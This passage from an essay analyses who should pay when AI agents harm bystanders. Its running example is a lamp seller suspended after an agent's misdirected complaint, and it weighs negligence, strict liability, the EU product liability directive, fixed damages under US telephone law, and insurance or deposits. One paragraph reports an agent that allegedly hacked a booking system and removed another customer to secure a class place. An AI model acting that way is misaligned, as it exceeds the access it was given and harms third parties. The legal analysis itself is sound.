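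Defamation suits the facts better, as long as an employee of the marketplace read the complaint. The complaint was false and identified her account, and it does not matter that the shop meant to accuse Northlight Lamps. She would have to show serious harm to her reputation, and the suspension is good evidence of that. The shop would claim privilege, and the outcome could depend on whether the owner, by letting an agent send complaints that nobody had read, showed that he or she did not care whether they were true.

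British law would give the seller a stronger claim if the agent had alleged infringement of a trade mark, registered design or patent. People who lose business because of unjustified threats to sue over those rights can claim damages, even if the sender was sincere. In 2022 a London court treated patent complaints made through Amazon's reporting system as such threats. These rules don't cover copyright.

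In the United States, section 512(f) of the Copyright Act might displace a seller's state-law claims over a copyright notice. That section would not cover a shop's false report that she sold counterfeits. She could sue the shop for defamation over that report if she could prove that it was at least careless and overcome any privilege.

The company that provides the agent service could foresee this error better than the shop could, particularly if other customers had reported it. That would help her prove carelessness, but she has no closer relationship with the service than with the shop. The service might count as a publisher if it sends complaints from its own account. The company behind the underlying model is even less connected to her, because it built a general-purpose product and had no part in choosing her. If the shop has to pay her, it may recover some of the money from the service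 under their contract, but she cannot enforce that contract herself.

She has a contract with only one of these businesses, the marketplace, and its terms probably allow it to suspend accounts after a complaint. However, an English court can refuse to apply an unreasonable term in a business's standard contract, and a marketplace normally has to give a business seller its reasons for a suspension. She could argue that the marketplace breached the contract by ignoring her evidence or, if software alone decided to suspend her, that it broke data protection law. She probably cannot sue it for defamation unless it told others, such as her customers, that she had copied the photographs.

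Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. In England a defamation claim normally has to start in the High Court, where legal costs could easily exceed £4,000. A data protection claim for £4,000 would rely on less settled law, but it could go through the county court's small-claims procedure, where the loser usually pays little of the other side's costs.

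## Would strict liability or fixed damages protect bystanders better than negligence?

In England, the owner of Northlight Lamp Co. would probably lose a negligence claim because courts rarely compensate purely economic losses. Strict liability with the same limit would not help her either. But the choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how carefully operators check their notices and how many they send. To compare these effects, this section assumes for now that she could recover her lost sales.

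### The harm that remains after a sensible check

The American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula in 1947, in a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of that harm, it is careless to skip the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a defendant is liable under this negligence test only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. Most precautions prevent only part of the harm, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the harm it would prevent.

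Suppose an operator sends 100,000 notices, 1% of them go to the wrong target, and each wrong one costs its victim $200. The total harm is $200,000. A $50,000 check would stop 80% of the errors and so prevent $160,000 of harm, which makes it careless to skip the check. If every victim claims, the operator's costs are:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong notices | 1,000 | 200 |
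| Harm to victims | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Operator's cost under negligence | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Operator's cost under strict liability | $200,000 | $90,000 |

Checking saves the operator money under either rule. But negligence leaves the remaining $40,000 of harm with the 200 people the operator still wrongly accuses, while strict liability makes the operator pay for it.

Strict liability would not force the operator to eliminate every error. A second check that cost $30,000 and halved the remaining harm would save only $20,000 in compensation, so the operator would skip it and compensate the victims instead.

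A victim also has less to prove under strict liability. To show negligence, the lamp seller needs to know what check was available, what it cost and how many errors it would have caught, and most of that information is in the operator's files. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the complaint named the wrong account and cost her money. Strict liability also gives the operator a reason to look for cheaper checks that no court would have thought to require.

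### Why the rule affects how many notices people send

Each notice costs the operator 50 cents to check and, say, five cents to send, and even with the check it causes an average of 40 cents of harm to bystanders. Under negligence, the operator will send any notice it values at more than 55 cents. Under strict liability, the operator also pays for the harm, so it will send only notices it values at more than 95 cents.

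Suppose 20,000 of the notices concern old copies that hardly anyone visits, and removing each copy is worth 70 cents to the operator. Under negligence, the operator sends these notices and gains $3,000, while bystanders lose $8,000. It would not send them under strict liability.

Courts applying negligence mostly ask how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they did it too often, though a court could in principle ask whether the operator should have sent those 20,000 notices at all. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also notes that negligence may fail to curb excessive activity. This weakness matters more when agents make notices so cheap to send.

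### Should the developer or the operator pay?

Economists often favour making whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider", pay for it. Haykel (2025) argues in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that this is often the developer, which controls an agent's design, training data and safety measures. For example, an agent service might spend $100,000 on a feature that compares the account on a complaint form with the one on the offending page. If 2,000 shops use the service, that is $50 per shop, whereas hiring a programmer to do the same job for each shop at $1,000 would cost $2 million in total.

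Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, with responsibility shifting from user to developer as an agent becomes more independent. The levels are modelled on British law for self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability when they have no effective control over the driving.

The case for developer liability is especially strong when an agent does something its user would never have expected. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The developer could have tested the agent for this behavior, which the user could hardly have done.

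The lamp shop had much more control than the company behind the underlying model. The shop chose to file complaints, decided how many to send and let the agent send them unread. It also knew which sellers had permission to use its photographs, while the model company knew about neither the complaints nor the permissions.

Making only the developer pay would also shift some of the cost of careless operators' mistakes onto careful ones. Imagine two shops that each send 10,000 complaints through the same service. One makes 10 mistakes and the other makes 190. At $200 a mistake, they cause $2,000 and $38,000 of harm. If the service covers its liability by adding $2 to the price of every complaint, each shop pays $20,000. The careful shop pays for much of the careless one's harm, and neither saves money by making fewer mistakes. The service could charge each shop according to its record, but it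 would first have to find out about the mistakes.

Herbosch's answer depends on whether the victim chose to rely on the agent. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can compare products, read the warnings and check the advice. With good information, such users could protect themselves, and competition would reward better products. But a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car never chose the technology, and neither did a patient whose doctor used an AI tool without telling them. Leaving the loss with these people would not make anyone more careful, since they could not have avoided it.

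Herbosch therefore argues that unwilling victims should have claims against both the developer and the deployer, his term for the operator. Developers would generally be strictly liable. Deployers would owe a duty of care that rises with their understanding of the agent and its limits. In simple cases, this duty would come close to strict liability. If the agent service had warned the lamp shop about similar trading names, the shop would have little excuse for not comparing the accounts.

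This arrangement would suit the lamp seller, who could sue either business without first working out which one made the mistake. But it handles the volume problem poorly, because the operator decides how many complaints to send and, under Herbosch's framework, could still escape liability by taking care. For bulk complaints, it would make more sense to hold the operator strictly liable too and let it recover from the developer when a fault in the agent caused the error.

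According to Haykel, the RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would give developers immunity for errors by tools that licensed professionals use, provided the developers published details such as the tools' limitations and known failures. The professionals would remain responsible. That could work for a doctor's patients, since the doctor is easy to find and probably insured, but much less well for strangers who receive messages from a small business.

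Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Herbosch notes that American product liability law does contain strict rules, but courts usually treat an AI system's errors as design flaws, which they judge by a standard of reasonableness.

### Europe's new product rules

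The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. National rules under the directive are due to apply from 9 December 2026. They cover products that reach the market after 8 December, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Some countries are late, including Austria, where Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

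Only people can claim, not companies, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Compensation includes financial losses that result from such damage, for example wages lost through illness. But pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore does not cover the lamp seller's lost sales or the damage to her reputation. It does not cover her listings either, because she uses that data for business and the marketplace can restore it anyway.

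A few victims of false accusations could qualify. Someone wrongly reported for fraud might develop medically diagnosed depression that keeps them from working. If an agent's mistaken complaint led a host to delete the only copies of a family's photographs, the family might also have a claim. The host's part in the deletion would not reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the directive does not allow reductions for a third party's contribution to the damage.

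Even these claimants would have to prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that accuses the wrong person once in 500 complaints may not be defective by that standard. The directive does make proof easier. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

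Under the directive, the manufacturer is the company that develops the agent or sells it under its own name. A shop that uses someone else's agent is not liable. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with an October warning from JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their bank login would bear any resulting losses. The directive would not help those customers recover their money, though unlike bystanders, they chose to use an agent.

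The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the EU already had enough regulation. According to Herbosch, the withdrawn directive would have let courts presume a causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm. Reviving it would do little for the lamp seller, because she can already show that the marketplace suspended her because of the complaint, but no law compensates her kind of loss.

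### Fixed damages for small losses

Strict liability works as shown in the table only if victims claim compensation. A person who has lost $200 will rarely hire a lawyer, and in Michigan only about 7% of the fraud findings went through the appeals process. If 7% of victims claimed $200 each, the $50,000 check would save the operator only $11,200 in compensation, so skipping it would be cheaper even under strict liability.

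A legislature can correct for this by setting a fixed sum above the typical loss. If *H* is the average harm and *c* the share of victims who claim, the operator pays for all the harm it causes when the damages per claim are

*D* = *H* / *c*

With a $200 loss and a 7% claim rate, *D* is about $2,860. A smaller sum can still make the check worthwhile. At $1,500 per error and the same claim rate, the check saves the operator $84,000. At $500 it saves only $28,000, which is too little. Fixed damages should also raise the claim rate, since victims have more to gain and do not have to prove the size of their loss.

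American telephone law already provides fixed damages for some calls made without consent. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (GovInfo), callers generally need the prior consent of the "called party" to call a mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice. The current federal regulations (eCFR, *Delivery restrictions*) contain a similar requirement. Under the *US Code* (1999), the recipient can sue for $500 per violation or the actual financial loss, whichever is greater. A court can award up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so these rules can cover calls by AI agents.

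The law was strict about calls to wrong numbers. In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery*, a debt collector made automated calls to mobile numbers that debtors had supplied but that had since been reassigned to other people. The collector argued that the debtors' consent was enough. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the collector needed consent from the person who had the number at the time of the call, and that its honest mistake did not excuse it.

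Callers complained that they could not reliably tell when a number had been reassigned. According to a 2019 US Congress report, the FCC adopted an order in December 2018 to create a database of disconnected numbers. A caller can use it to check whether a number has been disconnected since the customer consented to be called. A caller who can prove that it checked first is protected from liability if the database wrongly showed that the number had not been disconnected.

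The database of reassigned phone numbers gives operators a clear and cheap precaution. Suppose an agent is due to call 10,000 former customers, and 2% of their numbers now belong to strangers. Without a check, the operator risks 200 claims of $500 each, or $100,000 in total. If each lookup cost one cent, checking every number would cost $100. Some strangers would still get calls because of gaps in the database, and an operator who had checked would owe them nothing. But operators and victims would not have to argue about what reasonable care requires.

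A similar law could make the sender of a misdirected complaint pay $500 or the victim's actual loss, whichever was higher, unless the sender could prove it had compared the account on the form with the one on the page. The lamp seller would recover her lost income without having to show a special relationship with the shop.

Email recipients have much less protection than people who receive phone calls. The main American law on commercial email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, allows regulators, state attorneys general and internet access providers to sue, but not ordinary recipients. Rob Pike could not have used it to claim damages for the AI Village agent's unwanted thank-you note. If the same agent had called his mobile phone with a synthetic voice and without his consent, he might have been able to claim $500. Calls interrupt people more than emails do, but a mistaken fraud report emailed to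 a bank can do far more harm than an unwanted call or thank-you note.

States can still let recipients sue over deceptive commercial emails. California sets damages of up to $1,000 per email but lowers the maximum to $100 if the sender carefully implemented reasonable measures to prevent violations. This rewards precautions while giving the victim some compensation.

### Fewer valid reports and more lawsuits

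Strict liability may discourage useful reports as well as careless ones. Suppose a web host's agent reports phishing pages to banks, with the same costs and error rate as the copyright notices. Each report costs the host 55 cents and is worth 70 cents to it, but saves the public $20 in fraud. Strict liability would add 40 cents for harm to bystanders, raising the host's cost to 95 cents and making the report unprofitable. The host would stop reporting, and the public would lose $20 for every 40 cents of harm avoided.

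The earlier argument about old copies depends on the operator receiving nearly all the benefit of its notices, which is roughly true of the lamp shop because it complains to protect its own sales. When most of the benefit goes to others, Herbosch suggests reducing the liability of developers and deployers, or spreading part of the cost across society through insurance or subsidies. A legislature could therefore exempt good-faith reports of fraud or child abuse and still apply the strict rule to commercial complaints.

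The law could also exempt anyone who sends only a few complaints a month, so that a photographer with one stolen picture would not risk $500 for an honest mistake. Operators might then split their complaints among several accounts to stay below the limit, so the limit would have to apply to each operator's total across all accounts.

Fixed damages can also attract people who want to be victims. Melody Stoops bought at least 35 mobile phones with prepaid numbers, hoping to sue over unlawful calls, many of them meant for the numbers' earlier holders. In 2016 a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed Stoops's case against Wells Fargo, partly because it found that someone who seeks out such calls suffers no real injury. Similarly, a copier might claim to be an innocent seller to collect $500 from the shop it copied.

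When a large group claims together, fixed damages can add up to far more than the harm. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million unlawful calls. At $500 each, the company owed more than $925 million. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that such a total could be unconstitutionally severe and sent the case back. The operator with 200 remaining errors would owe $100,000 if everyone claimed $500, or two and a half times the harm.

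Capping total damages would limit this problem, as would reducing them for operators that correct their mistakes within a day or two. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, federal courts would also dismiss claims by people who suffered no concrete harm, such as sellers named in complaints that the marketplace rejected without telling anyone.

### Operators who cannot pay

The threat of damages has little effect on an operator with few assets. If the company behind the 100,000 notices has only $10,000, it will not spend $50,000 on checking for errors to avoid damages it could never pay. A cheap agent lets even a very small business do this much harm. The European directive lets countries use compensation schemes when a liable manufacturer is insolvent, but it recommends against funding them with public money.

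Governments could require large senders to carry insurance. Interface suggests following the British approach to self-driving cars, in which the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The victim would not have to wait while the shop, the agent service and the model company argued about the cause.

Insurance can also encourage precautions if the premium reflects them. Suppose an insurer charges the expected claims plus 25% for its costs and profit. The operator would pay $250,000 for cover without the check and $50,000 with it, so spending $50,000 on the check would save it $200,000 in premiums. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the operator would have little reason to check anything.

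Insurers would struggle to set these premiums because nobody counts most misdirected messages. They would also face many claims at once if a faulty model update affected thousands of operators. Car insurers face less of this risk because most car accidents happen independently of each other.

Haykel discusses another option, a no-fault compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without requiring them to prove who was to blame. This would suit a bystander who cannot trace the sender. But if every developer paid the same levy into the fund, a careless one would save nothing by improving its product, so each developer's levy would have to rise with the errors its agents made.

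A deposit would give the victim a source of money even if the sender was anonymous or had disappeared. American federal courts similarly require a business seeking a preliminary injunction to provide security, in most cases, in case the court later finds that the injunction wrongly stopped the other side. A takedown notice can close a shop just as effectively, but the sender doesn't need a judge's approval or have to provide security.

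The marketplace could ask bulk senders of complaints, but not occasional ones, for a $1,000 deposit and pay $200 from it to each wrongly accused seller. An agent that was wrong 1% of the time would use up the money after about 500 complaints, and the marketplace would accept no more until the operator topped up the deposit. This would limit the damage without a lawsuit. But the marketplace would have to decide which complaints were wrong, and might favour a film studio whose business it wanted.

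Deposits are harder to arrange for email, because an accusation sent to someone's employer does not pass through a marketplace. In 2006 Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that strangers attach to each email a small bond that the recipient could keep if the message wasted their time. A ten-cent bond would cost a person almost nothing, but an agent that emailed 100,000 strangers would risk $10,000. Email providers would have to agree on a payment system, and ten cents would be poor compensation for anyone whose employer believed the accusation.
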